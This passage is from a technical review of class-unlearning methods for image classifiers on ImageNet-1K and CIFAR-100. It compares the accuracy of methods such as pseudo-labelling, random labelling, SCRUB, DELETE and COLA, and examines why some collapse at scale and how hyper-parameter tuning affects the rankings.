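The selection starts with the features that the ResNet-50 computes just before its final layer, a list of 2,048 numbers for each image. Averaging them over all images of a class gives one vector per class, $\mu_c$ for ImageNet class $c$ and $\nu_d$ for class $d$ of the second dataset. The similarity of the two classes is the cosine of the angle between these vectors:

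$$\cos(\mu_c,\nu_d)=\frac{\mu_c\cdot\nu_d}{\lVert\mu_c\rVert\,\lVert\nu_d\rVert}.$$

Kim and colleagues ranked the ImageNet classes by this similarity and put the top 100, 200 or 300 into the forget set. For Office-Home, they first matched its 65 classes, then added the next 35 most similar ones to reach 100. ImageNet-1K has only 59 bird classes, so the other 41 classes in the 100-class set for CUB are the non-bird classes most similar to birds by the network's measure.

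These are the forget and retain accuracies after the removal of 100 such classes:

| | Similar to Office-Home | Similar to CUB | Similar to DomainNet-126 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.0 / 76.2 | 0.0 / 74.9 | 0.0 / 76.4 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 1.1 / 80.0 | 0.7 / 78.6 | 1.1 / 79.5 |
| DUCK | 1.5 / 73.9 | 6.8 / 74.7 | 1.7 / 76.8 |
| Contrastive unlearning | 1.3 / 59.8 | 0.5 / 43.4 | 2.0 / 73.3 |
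| SCAR | 5.0 / 81.3 | 29.0 / 76.1 | 13.0 / 77.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 7.1 / 80.1 | 24.4 / 78.5 | 10.8 / 79.6 |
| SCRUB | 0.0 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 3.5 | 0.0 / 2.0 |
| Random labelling | 0.3 / 4.5 | 9.6 / 40.2 | 7.3 / 18.2 |

SCRUB destroyed the network in all three cases. Kim and colleagues reused the settings from the random classes instead of retuning the methods for these forget sets. With the settings for 300 classes, SCRUB was far too weak on random classes, where forget accuracy was still 55.6%. On the Office-Home classes, a forget set of the same size, the same settings were far too strong and reduced both forget and retain accuracy to 0.1%, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes.

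Lee and colleagues avoided this collapse, keeping 62.5% retain accuracy with SCRUB after removing the 100 classes most similar to CUB, compared with 3.5% in the older study. But SCRUB seems to need new settings for each forget set, which is a serious drawback when a single trial takes hours and a developer can't predict which classes people will ask to remove.

Reused settings may also explain the weak results for contrastive unlearning. Its retain accuracy was 43.4% after removing 100 bird-like classes, but 75.5% after removing 200 and 77.9% after removing 300, with different settings each time.

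Fine-tuning and SCAR had the opposite problem with the bird-like classes and forgot too little. Fine-tuning makes a network forget a kestrel only if some retained class becomes a better answer, and this probably happened too rarely because nearly all the birds were in the forget set, leaving few retained classes that look like a kestrel. DUCK may have struggled for a similar reason, since it moves each forget image towards the nearest centre of a wrong class, and that centre is further away when similar classes are missing.

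Pseudo-labelling worked on every forget set. Across all twelve combinations of class selection and number of classes, its forget accuracy stayed between 0.7% and 1.2%, and its retain accuracy was 1.2 to 3.8 points above the retrained model's. Random labelling's retain accuracy never exceeded 42.1% in these combinations.

### Two newer architectures

Kim and colleagues also removed 100 random classes from ConvNeXt-T, a more recent convolutional network, and Swin-T, a vision transformer. They left out DUCK and SCAR because they compared only methods that work on any architecture.

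| | ConvNeXt-T, forget / retain | Swin-T, forget / retain |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.0 / 92.7 | 0.0 / 90.0 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 1.5 / 89.9 | 4.3 / 86.2 |
| Contrastive unlearning | 2.8 / 83.4 | 2.1 / 80.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 79.4 / 92.5 | 63.4 / 88.6 |
| SCRUB | 0.0 / 0.1 | 8.2 / 28.0 |
| Random labelling | 0.5 / 0.7 | 6.4 / 8.0 |
| SalUn | 0.5 / 0.7 | 6.4 / 8.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 / 0.8 | 0.0 / 0.1 |

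Again, only pseudo-labelling and contrastive unlearning produced models that forgot the classes and remained usable. After SCRUB, ResNet-50 still classified two thirds of the retain images correctly, but ConvNeXt-T fell to chance. Fine-tuning caused almost no forgetting.

The retrained models are a weaker standard here than for ResNet-50, because they started from networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K rather than from random weights. ImageNet-21K is a larger collection that contains the ImageNet-1K classes, so the models were probably trained on the forget images during pretraining. Their forget accuracy is still zero, because their new final layers were trained without examples of those classes, so the accuracies in the table remain meaningful. But the models don't show what a network looks like when the forget images have had no influence on it.

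### Slips in the published tables

Several numbers in the study are inconsistent. SalUn's retain accuracy after the removal of 100 random classes is 19.7% in the main results but 22.1% in the appendix. Random labelling's retain accuracy is 14.3% in both places, which is 61.7 points below the retrained model, but the main table gives the gap as 62.7. Its AGL score of 0.12 matches the incorrect gap, and the correct gap gives 0.13. For contrastive unlearning on ConvNeXt-T, the printed gap in retain accuracy is 6.6 points but should be 9.3, and the average gap is also wrong, though the AGL score is correct.

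Two of the formulas also contain errors. The AGL formula lists the test-forget set twice and omits the test-retain set, although the published scores match the version with all four sets. The SalUn update, as printed, would train the network on the true labels of the forget images, which would strengthen what it should remove. The collapse in retain accuracy suggests that the actual code did something else, presumably random labelling on the selected weights.

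A table of spreads over the five runs is ambiguous because its caption treats standard deviations and 95% confidence intervals as if they were the same. None of these slips comes close to changing which methods worked and which failed, but they are a reason not to read much into differences of a point or two.

### Removing only five classes

Results look far better when the forget set is small. Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric For Strong Unlearning*, removed five ImageNet-1K classes from a ResNet-50 and ran each method five times. They also proposed a method of their own, COLA. Accuracies are in percent:

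| | Forget | Retain | Test | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.0 | 88.8 | 75.9 | 2,662 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.0 | 88.5 | 76.2 | 140 |
| SCRUB | 0.7 | 88.4 | 76.5 | 426 |
| COLA | 0.0 | 87.9 | 76.2 | 171 |
| Random labelling | 0.0 | 86.5 | 75.2 | 201 |
| SalUn | 10.3 | 86.3 | 75.5 | 794 |
| Bad Teacher | 2.0 | 84.0 | 73.4 | 212 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.0 | 80.8 | 71.5 | 212 |

SCRUB came within 0.4 points of the retrained model's retain accuracy and random labelling within 2.3, so the size of ImageNet-1K alone is not enough to make either method fail. Jeon and colleagues label the NegGrad+ row "gradient ascent", but they explain that they used the version with a retain term because plain gradient ascent is weaker.

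The two studies differ in the number of classes removed and apparently also in whether random labelling used retain images. Jeon and colleagues describe the method as training on relabelled forget images, but its running time indicates that they used retain images too. Retraining for 90 epochs took 2,662 minutes, or about 30 minutes per pass over the data, so a pass over five classes should take about 9 seconds. Random labelling took 201 minutes, enough for more than a thousand such passes or about seven passes over the full training set, and the latter is much more plausible. Kim and colleagues tried to remove twenty times as many classes and used no retain images to protect the rest, and either difference could account for part of the collapse.

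*Decoupled Distillation to Erase* (2025) tested SalUn on CIFAR-100 with and without retain images when removing a single class. Accuracy on the test images of the other 99 classes was 74.3% with retain images and 59.7% without, compared with 77.6% for the retrained model. Relabelling without retain images therefore does damage even on a small dataset with one class removed, and ImageNet-1K and a larger forget set make the damage worse.

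### DELETE and COLA

*Decoupled Distillation to Erase* introduces DELETE, which refines pseudo-labelling. Instead of giving each forget image a single new label, DELETE keeps all of the original model's probabilities except the one for the image's own class $u$, and rescales the rest to add up to 1:

$$q_k(x)=\frac{p_{\theta_T}(k\mid x)}{1-p_{\theta_T}(u\mid x)}\quad\text{for }k\neq u,\qquad q_u(x)=0.$$

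The network then trains to match these targets using only the forget images. If the original model gives a photograph 0.95 for apple, 0.03 for pear and 0.001 for lamp, the targets are 0 for apple, 0.6 for pear and 0.02 for lamp. Pseudo-labelling would set the target for pear to 1, while DELETE preserves how the original model ranks the less likely classes.

*Decoupled Distillation to Erase* uses Tiny ImageNet as its largest dataset, removing one class from it, and does not test on ImageNet-1K. As the number of classes removed from CIFAR-100 rises from 1 to 20, test accuracy on the retained classes falls from 67.0% to 59.4% with random labelling and from 70.7% to 40.6% with gradient ascent. With DELETE, it stays within 1.5 points of the retrained model's accuracy throughout. These results agree with the main ImageNet finding that, without retain images, a wrong label to which the original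 model already assigns a relatively high probability does much less damage than a random one.

When Lee and colleagues removed 100 random ImageNet-1K classes with DELETE, forget accuracy was 1.6% and retain accuracy 80.1%, almost the same as for pseudo-labelling in the 2025 table. On the 100 bird-like classes, which resemble each other, DELETE's forget accuracy rose to 9.7%, while pseudo-labelling's stayed at 0.4%. This may be because DELETE's published pseudocode masks only the image's own class, so the target for one removed bird can put most of its weight on another removed bird. Pseudo-labelling excludes all the removed classes.

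By contrast, COLA ("collapse and align") never uses the forget images. It first trains all the layers except the last to pull retain images of the same class together and push different classes apart. As the retained classes form tight clusters, images of the removed classes should fall into those clusters instead of staying separate. COLA then replaces the last layer with a randomly initialized one and trains the whole network normally on the retain images. The new layer is trained without any examples of the removed classes, which explains why forget accuracy is exactly zero in the five-class experiment.

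When Lee and colleagues used COLA to remove 100 random classes, forget accuracy was also zero, but retain accuracy was 72.6%, about 12 points below their retrained model's. On test images, the difference was only about 4 points. Much of the lost accuracy therefore reflected the original model's closer fit to its training images, which matters less to a user than accuracy on new images.

Few other researchers have tried removals of this size. *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions* (2026), for example, removes at most ten classes (5%) from Tiny ImageNet. The evidence on removing 100 or more ImageNet-1K classes comes mainly from two studies that share two authors and much of their training recipe, so their agreement is weaker evidence than an independent replication would be.

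## The same methods on CIFAR-100 and on ImageNet-1K

In *Erase at the Core*, Lee and colleagues unlearned a tenth of the classes in ImageNet-1K and a tenth of those in CIFAR-100, using the same architecture and unlearning methods. After random labelling, the model classified 98.0% of the retain images correctly on CIFAR-100, but only 9.6% on ImageNet-1K. Most other comparisons between the two scales combine papers that differ in network, forget set and baselines, so these experiments are the best available evidence of how scale affects a method.

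### The paired design

Lee and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on each dataset, then removed 10 random classes from CIFAR-100 and 100 random classes from ImageNet-1K. They used the same training recipe for each retrained model as for the original. They ran nine existing methods and their own, EC, which applies contrastive unlearning at several depths of the network.

Because the share of classes to forget is the same on both datasets, random labelling adds wrongly labelled images to each class in the same proportion, about a tenth of the class's own size. This is about 50 images per class on CIFAR-100 and about 128 on ImageNet-1K. The forget set grows from 5,000 images to about 128,000.

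The table gives forget and retain accuracy in percent. The average gap, in percentage points, is calculated from the four published accuracies (forget, retain, test-forget and test-retain).

| | CIFAR-100: forget | CIFAR-100: retain | CIFAR-100: average gap | ImageNet-1K: forget | ImageNet-1K: retain | ImageNet-1K: average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 97.0 | 97.5 | 42.7 | 79.0 | 80.0 | 40.2 |
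| Retrained model | 0.0 | 97.5 | 0 | 0.0 | 84.5 | 0 |
| DELETE | 1.5 | 97.5 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 80.1 | 1.9 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 4.6 | 97.5 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 79.5 | 2.0 |
| Contrastive unlearning | 0.1 | 97.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 75.8 | 2.7 |
| EC | 0.0 | 95.6 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 72.6 | 3.9 |
| COLA | 0.0 | 99.6 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 72.6 | 3.9 |
| SCAR | 0.3 | 97.6 | 0.5 | 5.2 | 79.0 | 4.0 |
| DUCK | 4.6 | 98.8 | 3.1 | 0.0 | 71.2 | 4.7 |
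| SCRUB | 0.0 | 97.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 67.5 | 7.8 |
| SalUn | 44.9 | 97.8 | 17.5 | 23.3 | 39.8 | 32.7 |
| Random labelling | 31.5 | 98.0 | 12.7 | 4.3 | 9.6 | 37.9 |

Every method has lower retain accuracy on ImageNet-1K than on CIFAR-100, partly because the original model, before unlearning, already scores 17.5 points lower on ImageNet-1K. That gap accounts for almost all of pseudo-labelling's drop from 97.5% to 79.5%. Compared with the original model on the same dataset, pseudo-labelling lost 0.6 points on ImageNet-1K, SCRUB 12.5, SalUn 40.2 and random labelling 70.5. On CIFAR-100, none of the four lost more than 0.3 points.

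Random labelling and SalUn were the two worst methods on both datasets, with by far the largest average gaps. The CIFAR-100 results barely separated the better methods. The average gaps of contrastive unlearning, SCAR, DELETE, SCRUB and COLA were within about half a point of each other there, but ranged from 1.9 to 7.8 on ImageNet-1K. SCRUB was practically level with DELETE on CIFAR-100, while on ImageNet-1K it was four times as far from the retrained model as DELETE was. Pseudo-labelling looked mediocre on CIFAR-100 but came second among the nine existing methods on ImageNet-1K.

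### Two different failures of random labelling

On CIFAR-100, random labelling forgot too little. The model still assigned the old label to 31.5% of the forget images and 19.0% of the test images from the removed classes. With SalUn, these figures were even higher, at 44.9% and 24.3%. The high retain accuracies come from models that hadn't fully forgotten the removed classes, so they don't show that random labelling can remove ten CIFAR-100 classes without damage.

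On ImageNet-1K, the method removed nearly all of the model's accuracy, including on the classes it was meant to keep. Forget accuracy fell from 79.0% to 4.3% and retain accuracy from 80.0% to 9.6%, leaving a difference of only about 5 points between them, compared with about 67 on CIFAR-100. The ImageNet-1K model's average gap of 37.9 is barely better than the 40.2 for the original model without unlearning.

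SalUn's higher retain accuracy on ImageNet-1K isn't much of an achievement. Its accuracy was 30 points higher than random labelling's on the retained classes, but also 19 points higher on the removed ones. SalUn is random labelling with half the weights frozen, and Lee and colleagues ran it for 10 epochs instead of 13, so one would expect it to change the model less and produce roughly this result.

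Part of the contrast between the datasets may therefore come from where each run stopped. If random labelling had continued on CIFAR-100 until forget accuracy reached zero, retain accuracy might have fallen there too. *Decoupled Distillation to Erase* reports such a drop after random labelling removed up to 20 CIFAR-100 classes.

### More images, more updates

At a batch size of 256, one epoch over the forget images takes about 20 updates on CIFAR-100 and about 500 on ImageNet-1K. For the same number of epochs, a method that trains only on forget images therefore makes about 25 times as many updates on ImageNet-1K, with no retain images in the batches to help preserve what the network learned from them.

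This would explain both failures, with too few updates on CIFAR-100 and too many on ImageNet-1K. Lee and colleagues list one learning rate, number of epochs and batch size per method, but don't say whether they used the same values for both datasets. If they did, and if the four methods in this table used only forget images, the total numbers of updates are as follows.

| | Learning rate | Epochs | Batch size | Updates, CIFAR-100 | Updates, ImageNet-1K |
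|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labelling | 0.000005 | 13 | 256 | 260 | 6,500 |
| SalUn | 0.000005 | 10 | 256 | 200 | 5,000 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 0.00005 | 20 | 256 | 400 | 10,000 |
| DELETE | 0.0005 | 40 | 128 | 1,600 | 40,000 |

However, the number of updates can't be the whole explanation, since thousands of updates on forget images evidently don't ruin a network by themselves. On ImageNet-1K, pseudo-labelling made more updates than random labelling, at ten times the learning rate, and the model lost almost no accuracy. DELETE made about six times as many, at a hundred times the learning rate, and retain accuracy was unchanged. The learning rates aren't strictly comparable, because some of these methods may have used Adam, which rescales each weight's step, and others plain gradient descent.

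Kim and colleagues varied the size of the forget set on ImageNet-1K. Their results for random labelling show little about the effect of size, because the method had already failed at the smallest size and the settings changed with the number of classes.

A more useful test would be to remove only four ImageNet-1K classes, using forget images alone. Four classes hold about 5,100 images, almost as many as the CIFAR-100 forget set, so 13 epochs would again take about 260 updates. If retain accuracy stayed high, the size of the forget set would be the likely cause of the collapse. If it didn't, the cause would be something about the larger dataset or its network. The run would take about a minute, based on the 25 minutes that Kim and colleagues needed for 100 classes.

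### The missing retain images

A lack of retain images is not enough on its own to cause a collapse. Kim and colleagues ran pseudo-labelling on forget images only, as they did random labelling, and the model stayed accurate on the retained classes.

A method can lose accuracy even when it trains on retain images. In the paired experiment, DUCK and COLA both train on them, yet on ImageNet-1K they lost 8.8 and 7.4 points of retain accuracy compared with the original model. Their test accuracy fell less, by 4.1 and 2.7 points.

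Retain images may still prevent damage from random labels. They reduced it for SalUn when *Decoupled Distillation to Erase* removed one CIFAR-100 class. Random labelling also did little harm when Jeon and colleagues removed five ImageNet-1K classes, apparently with retain images in the training data. Neither result shows how much damage retain images would prevent when 100 classes are removed.

### Random labels and likely labels

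Of the possible causes, the choice of wrong label has the strongest experimental support. Random labelling and pseudo-labelling use the same loss and forget set, but two studies found that their retain accuracies on ImageNet-1K differed by 65 to 70 points. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because pseudo-labelling used a higher learning rate and more epochs. But those differences should have made it more destructive than random labelling if the labels didn't matter.

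One way to see why the labels matter is to count how much arbitrary information they contain. Suppose each of $n$ forget images gets one fixed label, drawn from the $K-1$ wrong classes. Recording the labels takes

$$n\log_2(K-1)\ \text{bits}.$$

For CIFAR-100, the labels contain $5{,}000\times 6.63$, or about 33,000 bits (4 kilobytes). For ImageNet-1K, they contain $128{,}000\times 9.96$, or about 1.3 million bits (160 kilobytes). To fit all the labels, the network would have to memorise 38 times as much on ImageNet-1K, with no visual regularity to help.

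Pseudo-labels add nothing to memorise in this sense, because the original network computes them itself.

A ResNet-50 has about 102 megabytes of weights, so 160 kilobytes of labels shouldn't exceed its capacity. More likely, learning the labels disrupts the layers that recognise everything else, because the network must use those layers to amplify tiny differences between images if it is to label two nearly identical photographs of a dog "lamp" and "canoe". This explanation is plausible, but neither study tested it, and it assumes fixed labels. Labels that change every epoch instead train the network to be uncertain, and without retain images that uncertainty may extend to images it should still recognise.

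Likely labels are also closer to the ones a retrained model gives. *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting* found that models retrained without a class often assign its images to a similar class. For example, a model retrained without automobiles may classify them as trucks. Pseudo-labelling pushes the model in roughly that direction, while random labelling mostly pushes it towards answers that a retrained model would never give.

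On CIFAR-100, the choice of label hardly affected retain accuracy, which was 97.5% with pseudo-labels and 98.0% with random ones. Forget accuracy differed much more, at 4.6% with pseudo-labels and 31.5% with random ones. This fits the idea that likely labels are easier to learn, although pseudo-labelling's higher learning rate would also help it forget faster. Overall, the evidence suggests that random labels do the most damage when the network trains on many of them for a long time with nothing to protect the other classes.

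### Does a closer fit protect the network?

The original CIFAR-100 model fits its training data much more closely than the original ImageNet-1K model does. A network may still classify a memorised image correctly after weight changes that would make it misclassify a borderline one. If so, the same amount of change to the weights would alter more predictions on ImageNet-1K.

The test images offer a check, since the networks haven't memorised them. Before unlearning, the two models were almost equally accurate on test images of the retained classes. If memorisation had merely hidden the damage on CIFAR-100, it should show up here:

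| | CIFAR-100: test-retain | ImageNet-1K: test-retain |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 75.3 | 76.5 |
| Retrained model | 75.9 | 77.6 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 75.6 | 75.6 |
| SCRUB | 74.0 | 65.7 |
| SalUn | 75.5 | 35.9 |
| Random labelling | 75.9 | 9.0 |

Random labelling lowered test accuracy by 67.5 points on ImageNet-1K but raised it slightly on CIFAR-100. Since the contrast also appears on test images, the looser fit explains little of it for random labelling. The accuracies alone can't rule out an indirect effect, because overfitted networks are often overconfident on new images too, and a confident prediction takes more disturbance to change.

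The results for the two newer architectures in Kim and colleagues' experiments also count against the weaker version. Retrained ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T models fitted the retain images much more closely than the ResNet-50 did, yet random labelling still reduced retain accuracy to 8% or less. These networks also differ in design and were pretrained on a larger image collection, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fit, but a close fit clearly didn't prevent the drop in accuracy.

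### SCRUB and the push without a limit

SCRUB's result on ImageNet-1K needs a separate explanation, because SCRUB trains on retain images and doesn't give forget images random labels. Kim and colleagues suspect that its unbounded forget term is the cause, but the term is also unbounded on CIFAR-100, where SCRUB removed ten classes almost perfectly. The cause may again be too few updates on ImageNet-1K.

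At the batch size of 128 that Lee and colleagues list for SCRUB, one pushing epoch takes about 40 updates on CIFAR-100 and 1,000 on ImageNet-1K. Suppose every update lowers a forget image's score for its old class by 0.1, and the image changes class after a total drop of 3. The epoch would then lower the score by 4 on CIFAR-100, just past the point where the label changes, and by 100 on ImageNet-1K. Almost all of the drop on ImageNet-1K is useless for forgetting, and the extra updates can disturb weights that other classes need. If the loss had a minimum, the push would weaken as the model approached it.

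The restoring epochs grow too, from about 350 updates to about 9,000, so the ratio of restoring to pushing stays at nine to one. But the network can drift further before any restoration starts. The 12.5-point loss of retain accuracy on ImageNet-1K would then mean that restoration repaired most but not all of the damage.

The five-class experiment by Jeon and colleagues fits this account. Five ImageNet-1K classes hold about 6,400 images, close to the size of the CIFAR-100 forget set, and SCRUB removed them with almost no damage. But Jeon and colleagues used their own settings and training recipe, which may partly explain the agreement.

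The larger removals fit the instability explanation less well. When Kim and colleagues removed 300 random classes, SCRUB forgot too little, which suggests that the balance between pushing and restoring had shifted with the settings. The explanation is still a conjecture, and a direct test would replace SCRUB's divergence with a bounded one, as *f-SCRUB* does, and change nothing else in the ImageNet-1K experiment.

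### Other differences between the two experiments

Experiments on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K differ in image size and in the training of the original model, as well as in the number of images. CIFAR-100 pictures measure 32 by 32 pixels, while networks usually take ImageNet photographs at 224 by 224, about 49 times as many pixels. Lee and colleagues trained the original models for 150 epochs with a batch size of 128 on CIFAR-100, or about 59,000 updates, and for 182 epochs with a batch size of 256 on ImageNet-1K, or about 911,000. An unlearning method therefore starts from a differently trained network on each dataset, even though the architecture has the same name.

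Lee and colleagues picked each method's settings by a combined score that also rewards change in the network's inner layers. On ImageNet-1K, the ruined random-labelling model scores 28.7, while the pseudo-labelled model, which works well, scores 24.2. A gentler run of random labelling might have kept more accuracy but scored lower, and so not been chosen. Kim and colleagues reported a similar collapse in an earlier study, so the score probably didn't cause the collapse, but it could have made it worse.

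Lee and colleagues report one figure per method for each accuracy measure, with no spread over repeated runs or different choices of removed classes. On CIFAR-100, the ten removed classes have only 1,000 test images in total, and removing a different ten could easily shift the results by a few points. A shift of that size matters when comparing the better methods, whose results are close, but it can't explain a loss of 70 points.

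The tables of settings give the random-labelling baseline's learning rate, epochs and batch size, but not whether its batches contained retain images. For ImageNet-1K, they almost certainly did not. If nine in ten images had been correctly labelled retain images, 13 epochs of training at such a low learning rate would be very unlikely to end with a retain accuracy of 9.6%. Two of the three authors had also run the version without retain images in their previous study.

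The CIFAR-100 result is harder to interpret. The original model misclassified 2.5% of the retain images. If its errors were spread evenly over the other 99 classes, about a tenth of them went to the ten removed classes, so suppressing those classes could raise retain accuracy by about 0.26 points at most. Random labelling raised it by 0.52 points. The network seems to have improved on the retained classes in some other way, and having retain images in the batches would easily explain this. The difference is small, though, and could have other causes, such as random cropping during evaluation. If the batches included retain images on CIFAR-100 but not on ImageNet-1K, the two random labelling results would come from different methods, and comparing them would reveal little about the effect of scale.

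### Random labelling with retain images

The obvious missing experiment is random labelling with retain images on ImageNet-1K, removing the same 100 classes from the same ResNet-50. Together with pseudo-labelling, it would complete a comparison of two labels and two kinds of training data. Retain accuracy is known for only half of the combinations, if the published runs used forget images alone:

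| | Random labels | Pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|
| Forget images only | 9.6% | 79.5% |
| Forget and retain images | Missing | Missing |

The experiment is practical to run. Retraining took Kim and colleagues about 25.6 minutes per epoch on the 900 retained classes, so an epoch over all 1,000 would take about 28.5 minutes. Thirteen such epochs would take roughly six hours, or 8% of the retraining time, which is similar to SCRUB's running time. The learning rate would need a new search, because forget images would make up only a tenth of each batch.

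If retain accuracy stayed near 80% and forget accuracy fell close to zero, the collapse would be specific to the version without retain images, and random labelling would remain a usable baseline at this scale. The main difference from pseudo-labelling would then be running time, with random labelling taking about twelve times as long. If retain accuracy still fell far below the original model's, random labels would be harmful even with nine correctly labelled images for every wrongly labelled one, and the good results on CIFAR-100 benchmarks would not predict performance on ImageNet-1K.

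## How competing methods are tuned

Hyper-parameters are settings chosen before an unlearning method runs, such as the learning rate, the number of epochs and the weights on the terms of its loss. A published score therefore reflects one choice of settings. On at least one ImageNet-1K task, a different choice reversed the ranking of SCRUB and random labelling.

### Defaults, shared settings and grids

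The easiest approach is to copy the settings from the paper that introduced each method, as Li and colleagues did in *MUBox*. Cadet and colleagues note that earlier comparisons tended to use these defaults, which may have made some methods look weaker than they are. Few settings are available to copy for ImageNet-1K. Kim and colleagues found that most of the original papers omit details that matter for unlearning many classes from a large dataset.

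Running every method with one shared configuration would be unfair, although it would also take little compute and look even-handed. Cheng and Amiri came close to this when they picked every method's learning rate from the same four values. The settings that Lee and colleagues selected differ widely between methods. Their learning rates run from 0.000005 for random labelling and SalUn to 0.001 for DUCK, a factor of 200, and the number of epochs runs from 3 for COLA to 40 for DELETE. Even allowing for the methods' different optimisers, a learning rate that suits DUCK would probably wreck a network under random labelling.

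Kim and colleagues ran a separate grid search for each method, trying every combination of a few learning rates and numbers of epochs. Ten epochs were enough for the four methods that train only on forget images. They capped the others at 15 epochs for DUCK, 20 for SCAR, 40 for fine-tuning, 80 for contrastive unlearning and 90 for SCRUB.

A grid search helps only if the grid covers the useful range. *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?* (2025) tunes SCRUB on ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 with a grid of four learning rates from 0.0005 to 0.01 and five weights for the loss on true labels. Lee and colleagues chose a learning rate of 0.00005 for SCRUB, a tenth of the smallest value in that grid. Anyone who used the same grid on ImageNet-1K might never try a setting that works.

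### Three hundred trials for every method

Cadet and colleagues gave each method the same number of trials. They used Optuna, a program for automatic hyper-parameter searches, and ran three searches of 100 trials per method, each starting from an original model with different initial weights. A trial means unlearning once with one combination of settings and scoring the result. The search minimised four terms, which add up to

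$$\mathcal{L}=\tfrac13\Big(|\Delta_{\text{retain}}|+|\Delta_{\text{forget}}|+|\Delta_{\text{val}}|\Big)+|2m-1|.$$

Each $\Delta$ is the difference in accuracy, as a fraction, between the unlearned and retrained models on the retain set, the forget set or a validation set that neither model trained on. The number $m$ is the accuracy of a simple membership inference attack. Random guessing gives $m=0.5$, which makes the last term zero.

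For a candidate whose accuracy is off by 3, 6 and 3 points and whose attack accuracy is 55%, the accuracy terms add up to 0.04 and the attack term is 0.10, for a total loss of 0.14. The attack term dominates, although Cadet and colleagues describe these weights as a balance between accuracy and resistance to attack. A rise in attack accuracy from 50% to 55% adds as much to the loss as moving accuracy on one of the three sets another 30 points away from the target.

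This may explain why Masked-Small-Gradients, which tied for first in their ranking, lost so much accuracy on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18. Its accuracies were 9, 17 and 17 points below the retrained model's, using test images in place of validation images. The search's penalty for those losses is 0.14, no more than it would be for an attack accuracy of 57%. A search with these weights will therefore favor settings that lose a lot of accuracy for a modest gain against the attack.

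The final results come from test images not used in the search. The searches and final runs together produced 5,580 unlearned models for each pairing of dataset and network, or 50,220 across all nine pairings. The plan for a stronger attack was 32 searches of 200 trials each, or 6,400 trials per method.

With the same number of trials, a method with more settings is searched less thoroughly. On a grid, $k$ trials spread over $d$ settings allow $k^{1/d}$ values for each. With 300 trials, that is about 17 values per setting for a method with two settings, but just over two for SCRUB, which has seven settings, counting both batch sizes. Optuna doesn't use a fixed grid and can concentrate on promising regions, which reduces this disadvantage but doesn't remove it.

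### Grids of unequal size

In their grid searches for class removal, Vahedifar and colleagues tried 24 candidate settings for SCRUB, 25 for SSD, 32 for their own method, and 36 for UNSIR, which first impairs a network and then repairs it.

Searching 36 candidates instead of 24 gives a method little extra advantage. If all of a method's candidates are equally good and measurement noise has a standard deviation of one point, the best of 24 will look about 1.9 points better than it really is. The best of 36 will look about 2.1 points better, so the larger grid gains only 0.2 points by luck. Comparing the best of 300 candidates with a single default, however, gives the searched method a lead of about 2.9 points from noise alone.

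Including a good candidate in the grid matters far more. After their search, SCRUB reduced forget accuracy to zero on CIFAR-10 with a small convolutional network. On CIFAR-100, with the same type of network, the unlearned model still recognised 64.3% of the images in the removed class, down from 70.0% before unlearning. Lee and colleagues used SCRUB to remove ten CIFAR-100 classes and reduced forget accuracy to 0.02%, though with a larger network.

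Either none of the 24 candidates worked, or the selection rule rejected the ones that did. Vahedifar and colleagues selected candidates under a constraint on accuracy relative to the retrained model, and a candidate that hardly changes the network easily meets that constraint. In both cases, the 64.3% is better evidence about the search than about SCRUB.

The settings they chose for their own method vary between random seeds. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, the method treated 35%, 1% and 20% of the network's weights as shared between forget and retain images on the three seeds. The average over seeds therefore combines results from three quite different versions of the method. Many settings probably scored about equally well on the validation images, and chance decided between them.

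### SCRUB on the bird-like classes

The two ImageNet-1K studies disagree about SCRUB on the 100 bird-like classes. Kim and colleagues, in the older study, had reused their settings from random classes, while Lee and colleagues ran their own search. Accuracies are in percent, and the average gap, in points, covers all four accuracies:

| | Kim: forget / retain | Kim: average gap | Lee: forget / retain | Lee: average gap |
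|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.0 / 74.9 | 0 | 0.0 / 74.9 | 0 |
| Random labelling | 9.6 / 40.2 | 22.6 | 10.5 / 39.5 | 23.4 |
| SCRUB | 0.0 / 3.5 | 35.4 | 9.7 / 62.5 | 10.8 |

SCRUB is clearly worse than random labelling in the older study, but its average gap is less than half as large in the newer one. Differences between the original models probably don't explain this, because the two studies' retrained models agree to within a tenth of a point and their results for random labelling are nearly the same. The remaining explanations are SCRUB's settings or some other detail of how each group implemented it. The newer version still didn't solve the task, because part of its better retain accuracy came from forgetting less.

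On random classes, the two studies' versions of SCRUB had forget and retain accuracies within about a quarter of a point of each other, but on bird-like classes the versions were 59 points apart. Settings that score well on the forget set used for tuning can therefore ruin the network on a different forget set.

Lee and colleagues may also have reused settings, so reuse alone may not explain the poor result. They list only one learning rate, number of epochs and batch size for each method, although they tested several tasks. On the vision transformer Swin-T, SCAR's retain accuracy was 0.1% and its combined score was 0.49 out of 100. They would hardly have chosen those settings if they had searched on Swin-T, so the settings probably came from ResNet-50. If they also used SCRUB's settings for random classes on bird-like classes, SCRUB doesn't need a new search for every forget set, only settings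 with a wider safety margin.

SCRUB's sensitivity to its settings also depends on the task. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) compared many settings on CIFAR-10 in two tests. In one, SCRUB improved gradually across the settings tried. In the other, which used poisoned training images, SCRUB worked only with specific settings, and SSD was highly sensitive as well. Only a few of the SCRUB settings that preserved the most accuracy on the poisoned data also unlearned well, so someone tuning for accuracy alone would most likely have picked one that failed.

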